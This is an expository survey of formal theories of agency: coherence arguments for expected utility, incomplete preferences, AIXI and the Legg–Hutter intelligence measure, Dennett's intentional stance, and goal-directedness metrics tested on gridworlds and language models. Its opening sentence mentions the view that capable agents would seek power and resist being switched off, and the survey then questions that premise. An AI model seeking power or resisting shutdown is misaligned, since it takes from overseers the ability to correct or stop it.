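If both are true, sufficiently capable artificial agents will act as expected-utility maximisers. Writers often go on to suggest that such agents would seek power and resist being switched off.

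Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no theorem establishes the first premise. The three representation theorems derive expected utility from axioms and do not mention exploitation. "Dutch book" arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Complete class theorems concern inferior strategies, but they assume complete and transitive preferences.

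A critic replied to Thornley with a small theorem. If an agent has a price for switching between any two possible worlds, and nobody can profit by taking it through a series of switches back to where it started, then its preferences contain no three-step cycle. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that avoiding cycles falls well short of maximising expected utility. The critic agreed that no theorem met Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem, but found the definition odd, since English summaries of theorems usually leave out some assumptions.

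A result by Bruno de Finetti comes closer to the first premise. *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) describes an individual who prices gambles with bounded numerical payoffs. If the gambles include every fixed sum and every combination of other gambles in the set, the individual is safe from a guaranteed net loss exactly when the prices are expected values. But an agent that prices every gamble has already put them all on one scale, which is much of what completeness requires.

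The second premise is doubtful for other reasons. An exploitable preference does no harm if nobody offers the trades that exploit it. Removing every such weakness also takes effort that developers could spend on more useful abilities. Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires, whereas the premise is a prediction about what developers will build.

### Preferences with gaps

The economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Thornley gives the example of someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. The person prefers neither, even when a dollar is added to the egg. Someone indifferent between the two would then prefer the egg, so this person's preferences have a gap. No utility function can represent the gap, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar, yet the person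 prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. *Why Not Subagents?* makes the same point with pizza toppings.

A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences if one option counts as preferred only when every function in the set favours it. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) proves a theorem of this kind, in which the set is in general infinite. Dropping the completeness axiom therefore widens the class of agents but keeps much of the mathematics.

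An agent with gaps in its preferences could also lose money through a series of swaps, but its preferences don't force it to make them. The owner of the egg might swap it for the album, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, having no preference either time. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing something worse than an option one has already turned down, so an owner who has given up the egg keeps the album. The policy never requires acting against a preference, provided that strict preferences are transitive and the agent can foresee its offers and reason backwards from them. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a related rule and proves that it protects agents with incomplete preferences from sure losses, even in many uncertain situations.

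Critics worry that an agent following such rules will gradually fill the gaps in its preferences and end up acting as if they were complete. Petersen answers with the example of a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but both plans were open to it at the start. Unforeseen options can lead the agent to fill some gaps, though Petersen proves a limit on how many. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that, under the rule, the agent still fills all the gaps, but at the first step instead of gradually.

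The critics have a point, because the gap may never appear in the record of an agent's choices, even though it is part of the agent's policy. If two copies of the same agent each make a first choice, one may take the album over the egg plus a dollar, while the other takes the egg over the album plus a dollar. No single utility function fits both choices. But Thornley's policy prevents one agent from making them in succession, because after turning down the egg plus a dollar it will not accept the plain egg.

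Data collection can also hide gaps in people's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the data for aligning AI systems with human values usually come from people who must choose between two alternatives and cannot call them incomparable. Forcing a choice can make a fully rational person look imperfectly rational. If "preference" just means what someone would choose when forced to, completeness holds by definition.

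Gaps also create a puzzle about risk. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. The left box now offers the same chances as the right, but of slightly better prizes. Yet however the coin landed, the person has no preference between the actual contents of the two boxes. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson argue that the person must prefer the left box. The set of utility functions gives the same answer, because every function in it assigns the left box a higher expected utility.

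### Rational attitudes to risk

Many people also break the independence axiom without seeming irrational. The economist Maurice Allais showed this in the 1950s with choices like the following, in which the organiser draws one of 100 tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
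| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 but L3 to L4. Within each pair, the last column is the same for both lotteries. Without that column, L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4, so independence rules out this combination of preferences.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's 2013 theory allows the preferences that Allais described. The value of a lottery is the utility of its worst outcome plus the sum of the possible improvements in utility, each weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. Expected utility is the special case r(p) = p. Suppose utility equals dollars and r(p) = p^1.25, which gives less weight to uncertain improvements than expected utility does. L1 is then worth about 2,395 and L2 is worth 2,400, while L3 is worth about 625 and L4 about 623, so the agent prefers L2 to L1 and L3 to L4.

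An agent like this can lose money when it makes choices in sequence. Suppose the organiser first announces whether the winning ticket is among the last 66, and offers the choice between L1 and L2 only if it is not. The agent would then face a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500, which it values at about 2,408, and would take it over a certain $2,400. Because the agent foresees that it will end up with L1, it would pay almost $5 in advance to commit to L2, although it could get L2 for free by choosing the certain $2,400 later.

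One response is to make a plan and stick to it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the agent would then have to choose against its preferences at the time. Thornley's policy avoids this difficulty because the owner of the album has no preference to override. Buchak instead defends paying to avoid free information.

Another response is to redescribe the outcomes. If the $0 in L1 is described as "$0 and the regret of having passed up $2,400", Allais's preferences fit expected utility. But unlimited redescription could make any pattern of choice fit. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. Whether someone has broken an axiom then depends on a prior judgement about which differences it is reasonable to care about.

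### From preferences to agents

Despite these disputes, expected utility theory could still serve as an account of ideal agents. *We are confused about agency* says that it works well for them, but that an equally clean theory of limited agents is unlikely. A commenter replies that the theory's anomalies suggest a better theory is yet to be found.

As a criterion for agency, expected utility theory tests whether a full set of preferences obeys its axioms. But as McGregor and colleagues point out, the representation theorems take preferences as given, and behaviour does not reveal preferences unless we already know the agent's beliefs. A controller that turns a heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm might want a mild room and believe that the heater warms it. It would behave identically if it wanted an extreme temperature and believed that the heater cools the room. We also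 cannot ask it to choose between lotteries, since its only inputs are "cold" and "warm".

A language model can answer questions about lotteries, and *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimates models' utilities from their answers. This requires deciding to treat the answers as preferences, and the axioms provide no basis for that decision. Breaking the axioms also doesn't show that something is not an agent, since the candidate who pays the dean $60 has incoherent preferences but is still an agent.

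## AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

Expected utility theory leaves an agent's beliefs and goals open, whereas AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, specifies them almost completely. Its goal is to collect reward, and its beliefs start from a fixed weighting of all computable environments. Legg and Hutter later used the same weighting to define a measure of intelligence that applies to any policy.

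### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step t, the agent outputs an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept eₜ, made up of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the winnings are the reward. Always guessing one head wins half the time if the coins are fair, but a player who keeps count of the results may do better if they are biased. The designer can set a new task by changing what the environment rewards, without altering the agent.

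AIXI's initial weighting is a universal prior, meaning that every computable environment gets some weight. The weight of an environment ν is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν on a chosen universal machine, called the reference machine. (A universal machine can run the programs of any other machine.) Each extra bit halves the weight. Adding up the weighted predictions of all the environments gives a mixture, ξ:

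ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

An environment that gave low probability to what has already happened contributes little to this sum, so AIXI learns simply by using ξ. It then picks its next action by planning up to a final step m:

aₜ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| arg max | the action now, at step t, for which the rest of the formula is largest |
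| each Σ | a sum over the percepts that could follow the action just taken |
| each later max | the best next action, given the percepts up to that point |
| rₜ + … + rₘ | the total reward from now until the final step |
| ξ(e₁…eₘ \| a₁…aₘ) | the weight that the mixture gives to these percepts if the agent takes these actions |

A playground slide illustrates why the formula alternates between sums and maxima. Suppose an agent at the bottom can rest or climb. Resting earns 1/32 on the first step and 1/64 on the second. Climbing earns nothing on the first step, but sliding down on the second earns 1/4. An agent that looks only one step ahead rests. With m = 2, the agent climbs because the total reward is 1/4 rather than 3/64. Versions of AIXI with no final step give less weight to later rewards so that the total stays finite.

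### Scoring a policy

The Legg–Hutter measure applies the same weights to the performance of any policy π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

V(μ, π) is the expected total reward of π in environment μ. The sum covers all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. Legg and Hutter argue that the chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it does well in only one fairly complex environment. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward would score higher.

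A toy version has three environments. Each can give a reward of up to ½ on the first step, ¼ on the second, ⅛ on the third and so on. A device outputs "on" or "off" at each step.

- "On pays" pays whenever the output is on.
- "Off pays" pays whenever the output is off.
- "Trap" pays nothing on the first step. It then pays on every step as long as the device has never output off.

The constant policy always outputs "on". The switching policy starts with "on" and changes permanently to "off" if the first reward is 0. Suppose the shortest programs for the three environments are 2, 3 and 5 bits long on machine U.

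| Environment | Weight on U | Weight on V | Reward of constant policy | Reward of switching policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On pays | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Off pays | 1/8 | 1/32 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Trap | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 |

On machine U, the constant policy scores ¼ + 1/64, or about 0.27, and the switching policy scores ¼ + 1/16, or about 0.31. No policy scores higher than the switching policy, so it serves as AIXI in this example. Machine V is the same as U except that the programs for "off pays" and "trap" are swapped. This swaps the two scores, so the constant policy of the jammed thermostat ranks above the switching policy, which learns.

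### Dependence on the reference machine

Legg and Hutter based their measure on computation partly because all proposed models of computation had proved equivalent in power, so the measure seemed independent of any particular culture's idea of intelligence. The equivalence concerns which functions a machine can compute, but the measure also depends on program length.

Changing the universal machine, however, changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, which is the length of a program that translates between the machines. This result is called the invariance theorem, and the compression definition of randomness also relies on it. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the usual practice in algorithmic information theory, the study of program length, as proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

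The constant matters little for a string of a billion digits or for prediction over a long period. Hutter proved that a predictor using a universal prior makes a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence, and changing the machine changes that limit only by a constant. The constant matters more for an intelligence score, because the score is a weighted sum in which the shortest programs count for most. In the toy example, no program length changes by more than 2 bits, but this changes a weight by a factor of four and reverses the ranking. With a translation program of 100 bits, a weight could change by a factor of about 10^30.

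Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine could alter the relative intelligence of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect can be when nothing restricts the machine. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, they describe an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ while the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. A program can describe this environment, so a universal prior may give it a large weight.

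Suppose the prior gives this environment ten times the weight of ξ. The agent then assigns a probability of about 0.91 to losing all future reward if it departs from the policy. If the most it could earn is 1, it can expect at most about 0.09 from departing, so it will follow the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic. Experience cannot correct it, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions until the agent departs from the policy.

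A predictor sees the next digit whatever it guesses, so evidence eventually outweighs a bad prior. But an agent's actions determine which evidence it gets. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, but not necessarily the results of actions it never takes. A dogmatic prior can therefore keep AIXI following a policy that guesses one digit in three correctly, even though tossing a coin would get half of them right.

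The invariance theorem does not exclude such priors. In the example above, four extra bits are enough to run the old machine's programs on the new one. Running the new machine's programs on the old one takes roughly as many extra bits as a description of the old machine, the policy and the threshold.

An AIXI built on one universal Turing machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a Legg–Hutter measure that uses another. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. If only a fixed number of steps count, every policy is uniquely optimal under some universal prior. So if a system counted as an agent whenever it acted like an AIXI built on some machine over those steps, every system would be an agent.

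Leike and Hutter also found that a weaker standard, Pareto optimality, is trivial because every policy meets it, including AIXI. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every policy qualifies because, for any rival, there is a computable environment that rewards the policy and punishes the rival.

One could try to exclude bad machines by finding a natural one. Markus Müller tried to weight universal machines by how easily they imitate one another, but proved that no stable weighting of this kind exists. Requiring short translations to and from a standard machine still leaves the choice of that standard open. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) concludes more narrowly from the negative results that any class of machines suitable for induction must restrict the weights its members can give to other machines.

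*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to simplicity that motivates the weights. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers do without weights in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*. They compare an agent's score in each environment with the best score any agent in a chosen family gets there, and look for the agent whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the toy example, the constant and switching policies tie, since each falls short by ½ in one environment. If we add a policy that always outputs off, the constant policy's largest shortfall rises to 1 and the switching policy wins. The ranking no longer depends on a machine, but on which environments and policies we include.

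### Computability

AIXI is uncomputable for every choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove this by contradiction. If a program computed AIXI, another program could simulate it and serve as an environment that gives no reward while the agent acts as AIXI would, and the maximum reward forever once the agent does anything else. As AIXI learned from this environment, the expected reward of its own policy would fall almost to zero. But the environment has some positive weight in the prior, so at some point departing from the policy would have a higher expected reward. AIXI's policy would then not be optimal, which contradicts its definition.

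Some uncomputable functions are limit computable, which means that a program can keep revising its answer so that it approaches the correct one, even though nobody can tell when it is close enough. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable to be useful as a guide to practical research. The original AIXI with no final step is not limit computable on some machines.

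Together, two changes solve the problem and make AIXI limit computable on every machine. The first is to accept any action whose value is within a small margin of the best, because it can be extremely hard to tell whether two actions are exactly tied. The second is to count rewards from environments that end. The original definition ignores these rewards, so under it AIXI would prefer a tiny reward in a world that continues forever to a large one in a world that then stops.

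Hutter also proposed AIXItl, a version of AIXI that limits the length and per-step running time of the programs it considers. It is computable, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a prior that stops it from taking any action. Like AIXI, the Legg–Hutter measure is not computable, since no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating a score by testing the agent on randomly generated programs, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) explores whether this could become a practical test.

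### Agents inside their worlds

AIXI interacts with its environment from outside, and nothing that happens in the environment can change its policy. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who only watches the screen and presses buttons. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways physical agents differ from AIXI: they have no sharply defined input and output channels, they are smaller than the world they have to model, they can reason about and modify themselves, and they are made of the same kind of parts as their surroundings. Zimmermann and colleagues add that AIXI's environment waits while AIXI computes, while the real world keeps changing.

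AIXI also cannot represent other agents like itself. It considers only environments that programs can describe, and no program can describe an environment containing another AIXI. Two AIXIs playing a game are therefore not guaranteed to learn to predict each other. Theorists call this the grain of truth problem, because each agent's prior must give some weight to the truth.

One solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. It may answer at random in borderline cases, which avoids contradictions. An AIXI with access to the oracle is one of the things it reasons about. Wyeth and Hutter favour this approach, partly because some reflective oracles are limit computable, but they note that the agent still has unlimited computing power.

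Joint AIXI is a more direct approach that predicts its own actions and percepts as a single sequence. For some uncomputable sequences of actions, its predictor fails to learn even that each percept copies the action before it. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 lets the predictor learn any deterministic environment a program can describe. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that cause the failure.

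*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself. This can change which action is ideal, because the agent's own choices become evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two identical copies must each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In classical game theory, the rational choice is to defect. An embedded agent can reason that its copy will choose as it does, and cooperate. A universal prior supports this reasoning, because a universe with two similar agents takes a shorter program to describe than one with two unrelated agents.

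Universal agents with different designs can also end up performing about equally well. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe AIQI, which predicts the future reward from each action directly, without modeling its environment. They prove that its expected future reward eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best available, provided that its prior gives some weight to the truth. The size of that weight doesn't matter in the long run, so the result avoids much of the dependence on the reference machine. But the guarantee compares AIQI only with what is still possible after its past actions. In the toy trap, a device that has already output "off" meets this standard because no policy can earn any reward from then on.

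### What the measure offers as a criterion

The Legg–Hutter measure gives every policy a score once someone has specified the inputs, outputs and rewards. A thermostat has no reward input, but we can still score it as a policy that ignores rewards. It would probably score low, as would Deep Blue. Few environments reward switching a heater on and off. A rock also gets a positive score, because some environments reward an output that never changes.

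The measure includes no threshold above which a policy counts as an agent. One possible threshold is the score of a policy that acts at random, which is exactly ½ on a scale from 0 to 1 under a suitably symmetric prior. But a policy that seeks the least possible reward would score far below that. Leike and Hutter point out that such a policy is AIXI with the rewards reversed, and that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high. The lowest-scoring policy therefore plans as well as AIXI but has the opposite goal. An observer would have to infer that goal from the policy's behaviour, instead of fixing the rewards in advance, to recognise it as an agent.

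## Agents as systems whose behaviour goals predict well

People infer one another's goals from behaviour all the time, largely to predict what others will do next. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) bases an account of belief and desire on this habit. It contrasts three strategies for predicting a system, which Dennett calls stances.

From the physical stance, an observer predicts what a system will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. From the design stance, the observer ignores the materials and assumes that the system will behave as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But an observer would need the physical stance to predict what a clock full of liquid helium will do.

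An observer who takes the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. The observer works out which beliefs and desires the system ought to have in its situation, then predicts that it will act to satisfy those desires given those beliefs. A chess player usually has many legal moves, but only about half a dozen are worth considering. Someone who assumes that the player wants to win can rule out the rest without knowing anything about the player's brain or circuits.

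Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. This risks counting everything as a believer, and the risk is serious because McGregor and colleagues have proved that every system has at least a trivial interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals. For example, we could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will not move. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew that it would not move and chose its beliefs and desires to fit, so they add no predictive power.

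### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argues that a useful stance picks out something real, and uses compression to define when a pattern is real. Listing every dot in a picture of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular black bars with nine stray dots, the sender can instead give a short rule for the bars and the positions of the strays, which take about ten bits each. A pattern exists in the data if some description is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it, and the data are random if there is no such description.

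Dennett then considers a world whose physics is completely known. The Game of Life, invented by John Conway, is a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two keeps its state, and every other cell will be off. In principle, trillions of cells could form a computer that plays chess against itself. Applying the rule to every cell would predict its behaviour perfectly but take an enormous amount of calculation. An observer who recognises the chess player can instead work out white's best move and predict that white will play it. This takes very little work, though the prediction may fail if the program plays badly or stray debris breaks the machine.

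Different observers may also use different patterns in the same data. One might predict the next dot using a simple pattern with many exceptions, while another uses a complicated pattern with few. If both do better than chance, both patterns are real.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues choose between stances by calculation. They leave out the design stance and compare two kinds of description. A device description gives the system's output for each situation directly, while an agent description gives a goal from which the observer works out the best actions.

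Since the observer does not know which device or which goal to consider, the method averages over many. The device mixture, M_d, is a weighted average of the probabilities that all the candidate devices give to the observed outputs. The agent mixture, M_g, does the same for all the candidate goals. If the observer starts out thinking that "agent" and "device" are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

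P(agent | history) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

In the experiments, a triangle moves in four directions on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device mixture learns how the triangle tends to move in each situation, where a situation is the combination of what is in front of the triangle and the triangle's last move. The agent mixture has four equally likely goals, one for each balloon. An agent takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and the mixture averages over every value of ε from 0 to 1.

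Suppose the triangle moves right ten times along a corridor, in the same situation each time. The device mixture gives the first move a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5, the third 3/6 and so on, as the habit becomes clearer. Multiplying these gives a probability of 1/286 for all ten moves. Suppose moving right is the only best move for reaching the red balloon and is never a best move for the others. For an agent that wants the red balloon, the probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which multiply to 1/11. Red is one of four goals, so the agent mixture gives the ten moves a probability of about 1/44, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 0.87.

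If the corridor now turns, the situation is new, and the probability that the device mixture gives to the next move returns to 1/4. The agent mixture still gives a probability of about 11/12 to a best move for reaching the red balloon. A path that leads to one place through many different situations therefore favours the agent description, while a repetitive path favours the device description.

The table gives negative log likelihoods, meaning minus the natural logarithm of the probability each mixture assigned to the observed moves. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

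| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | below 0.001 |
| Heading straight for a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.999 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | above 0.999 |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | below 0.001 |
| Switching from one balloon to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | above 0.999 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

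The slow route shows that an agent does not have to be efficient. The balloon was hard to reach, so a goal still predicted the moves better than a set of habits did. Both mixtures predicted the random moves slightly worse than guessing each direction with equal probability, which would score 138.6. The method still gives "device" a probability of 0.92, because it has no category for behaviour that neither description fits.

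The result for switching depends on what kinds of agent the observer considers. When every agent had to keep one goal throughout, the agent mixture scored 92.1 and the device description did much better. Orseau and colleagues then allowed agents to change goals, with a probability that falls over time, which lowered the score to 30.3. The result for following walls might depend on a similar choice, because an observer could say that the triangle wants to avoid walls, and this was not one of the four goals.

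Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the probability subjective. They also suggest replacing the hand-picked devices with all computable ones, weighted by a universal prior. However, this limits how much better an agent description can predict behaviour than a device description, because a device can include a program that works out the best actions for a goal.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

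MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal with chance, not with a rival device. Their measure, MEG, applies to a causal model in which the observer has marked one or more variables as decisions and proposed a utility function that they might serve. In their mouse example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the mouse chooses a direction, and the utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The calculation has three steps:

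1. For every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies range from very bad to perfect at pursuing the goal, and assume as little else as possible about behaviour.
2. Find the one that best predicts the system's actual choices.
3. Measure how much better it predicts them than a uniform guess does.

In symbols, where π is the system's policy, p ranges over the policies from step 1, and n is the number of options for each decision D:

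MEG(π) = max E[Σ (log p(D | inputs) − log(1/n))]

The sum runs over the decisions, and the expectation E is an average over what happens when the system follows π.

For a single decision, the policies in step 1 choose each option with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's expected utility. At β = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and at large β it is almost always the best option. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, β = ln 2 fits best, because it makes that direction four times as likely as the other. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a uniform guess, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

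MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of MEG:

- Adding a constant to the utility function, or multiplying it by any number except zero, does not change the score.
- The score is never negative and never exceeds the sum of log n over all the decisions. A uniformly random policy scores 0, and a uniquely optimal policy scores the maximum.
- A system scores 0 for any utility function that its decisions cannot affect. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the most random one is just the uniform guess.

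Because the multiplier can be negative, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a policy's performance is to be an accident, and that consistent failure is as unlikely as consistent success. They note that one could instead give negative scores to policies that do worse than random. The reward-avoiding policy that comes last on the Legg–Hutter measure can therefore count as goal-directed under MEG.

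If the utility function is unknown, one can take the highest score over a class of utility functions. This can remove the need to look far ahead, because if a system's decisions affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for that variable as for the outcome. For example, a system that steers towards an outcome next week, and can affect it only through what happens tomorrow, must also show signs of steering towards something tomorrow.

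### Experiments on a cliff edge

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in Markov decision processes, environments where the next state depends only on the current state and action. They used CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top edge, while wind sometimes pushes it upwards. The reward for each step is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

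One experiment measured the MEG of the optimal policy for goal regions of increasing size. It calculated MEG for the true reward and also searched for the utility function that gave the highest MEG, using a small neural network to represent utilities.

| Length of goal region | MEG for the true reward | Highest MEG found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

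The score for the true reward mostly fell as the goal became easier. More policies do well on an easy goal, so doing well is weaker evidence of pursuing it. The highest score found stayed about the same, because the optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted that behaviour well. In the first row, the highest score found is lower than the score for the true reward, which can happen because the search may miss the best utility function.

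In the other experiment, they gradually raised ε, the probability that the policy moves at random. With ε at 0.1, MEG was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility function found, and both fell close to 0 as ε rose to 0.9. Even occasional random moves therefore removed nearly all of the policy's MEG for the true reward. This is probably because MEG models an agent as rarely making serious mistakes, whereas a policy that sometimes moves at random steps off a cliff as readily as it takes a harmless detour. Orseau and colleagues instead assume that an agent makes mistakes at the same rate however serious they are.

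The two methods can therefore disagree, even though both formalise the same idea. Suppose a mouse finds the cheese in all 20 trials, ten on each side. Its MEG is 0.69, the maximum. Under the formulas of Orseau and colleagues, this record has a probability of 1/121 if the mouse is a device with one habit for each side, and 1/21 if it is an agent that wants cheese. If cheese is the only goal considered, the mouse is an agent with probability 0.85. If cheese is one of ten equally likely goals and the other nine fit badly, that probability falls to 0.37, so the mouse is more likely to be a device.

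MEG depends on other choices by the observer. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would reveal little. The score also reflects only the situations the system encounters. Two almost identical policies can have very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the environment.

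### Capability and internal states

A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time might have a poor sense of smell, or it might not care much about cheese. MEG is 0.19 either way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as how fully a system uses the abilities it has:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with its abilities − random performance)

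In one task, language models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but the measurements were noisy. A separate test showed how accurately each model could measure when that was its only task, and a simulation estimated how tall its tower would be if it always measured that well. If random towers average 15 cm, a model's abilities would allow 18 cm and its actual towers average 17 cm, the model scores 2/3. Most of the models, which dated from spring 2025 or earlier, scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. The score separates effort from ability, but only for a system whose task and relevant abilities the observer already knows.

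In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should also look inside the system. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square on grids of different sizes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to the model's performance. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. But on grids where the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. An observer who considered only the goal square would treat these moves as noise, although they were partly predictable.

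Arghal and colleagues then decoded the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of where the model and its goal were. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map, so a move that looks like a mistake on the real grid can be sensible given what the model has represented. The intentional stance has always allowed for false beliefs, but Orseau and colleagues assumed in their gridworld tests that an agent knows where everything is.

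Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They imagine the mouse in a maze with no cheese, where random wandering does as well as any other policy. MEG is then 0, but they object that 0 is also the highest possible score in that maze, so every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. This seems harmless if MEG measures evidence, since a maze without cheese provides none.

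Rajcic and Søgaard's other objections are more serious. If a maze contains only one piece of cheese, a mouse's behaviour in it can't show whether the mouse wants cheese or that particular piece. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on the other's strategy, and the computation that known methods need to solve such problems grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively and is only a degree of fit between a system and somebody's model of it.

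### Whether prediction can make something an agent

Philosophical realists object that whether something is an agent should be a fact about the thing itself. The philosopher Robert Nozick made this objection by imagining Martians who know enough physics to predict everything on Wall Street from the movements of particles. They would not need the intentional stance. If people are agents because the stance is useful, they would be agents to one another but not to the Martians.

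Dennett replies that an observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. The Martians could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss something if they failed to see that many other movements would have had the same effect on the market. These movements share a real pattern, even for an observer who does not need it to make predictions.

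This reply fits poorly with Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern, which is that we already know what it will do, because the Martians also already know what we will do. The compression test offers a better reason, because "it stays put" is at least as short as any description of the lectern's beliefs and desires. MEG also excludes the lectern if staying put is its only option, since the maximum score is then log 1 = 0. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* further proposes that talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common.

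Some realists, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, have held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour also appears in structures in the brain. Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, objects that Dennett's notion of a pattern is too weak for realism and doesn't explain how the pattern relates to the physical level. Dennett argues that orderly behaviour need not come from an equally orderly internal process. A program can make a picture of black bars by printing perfect bars and adding noise, or by starting with blurred bars and repeatedly sharpening the contrast. Decoding a system's internal activity might show which kind of process it has, but on Dennett's view the pattern is real either way.

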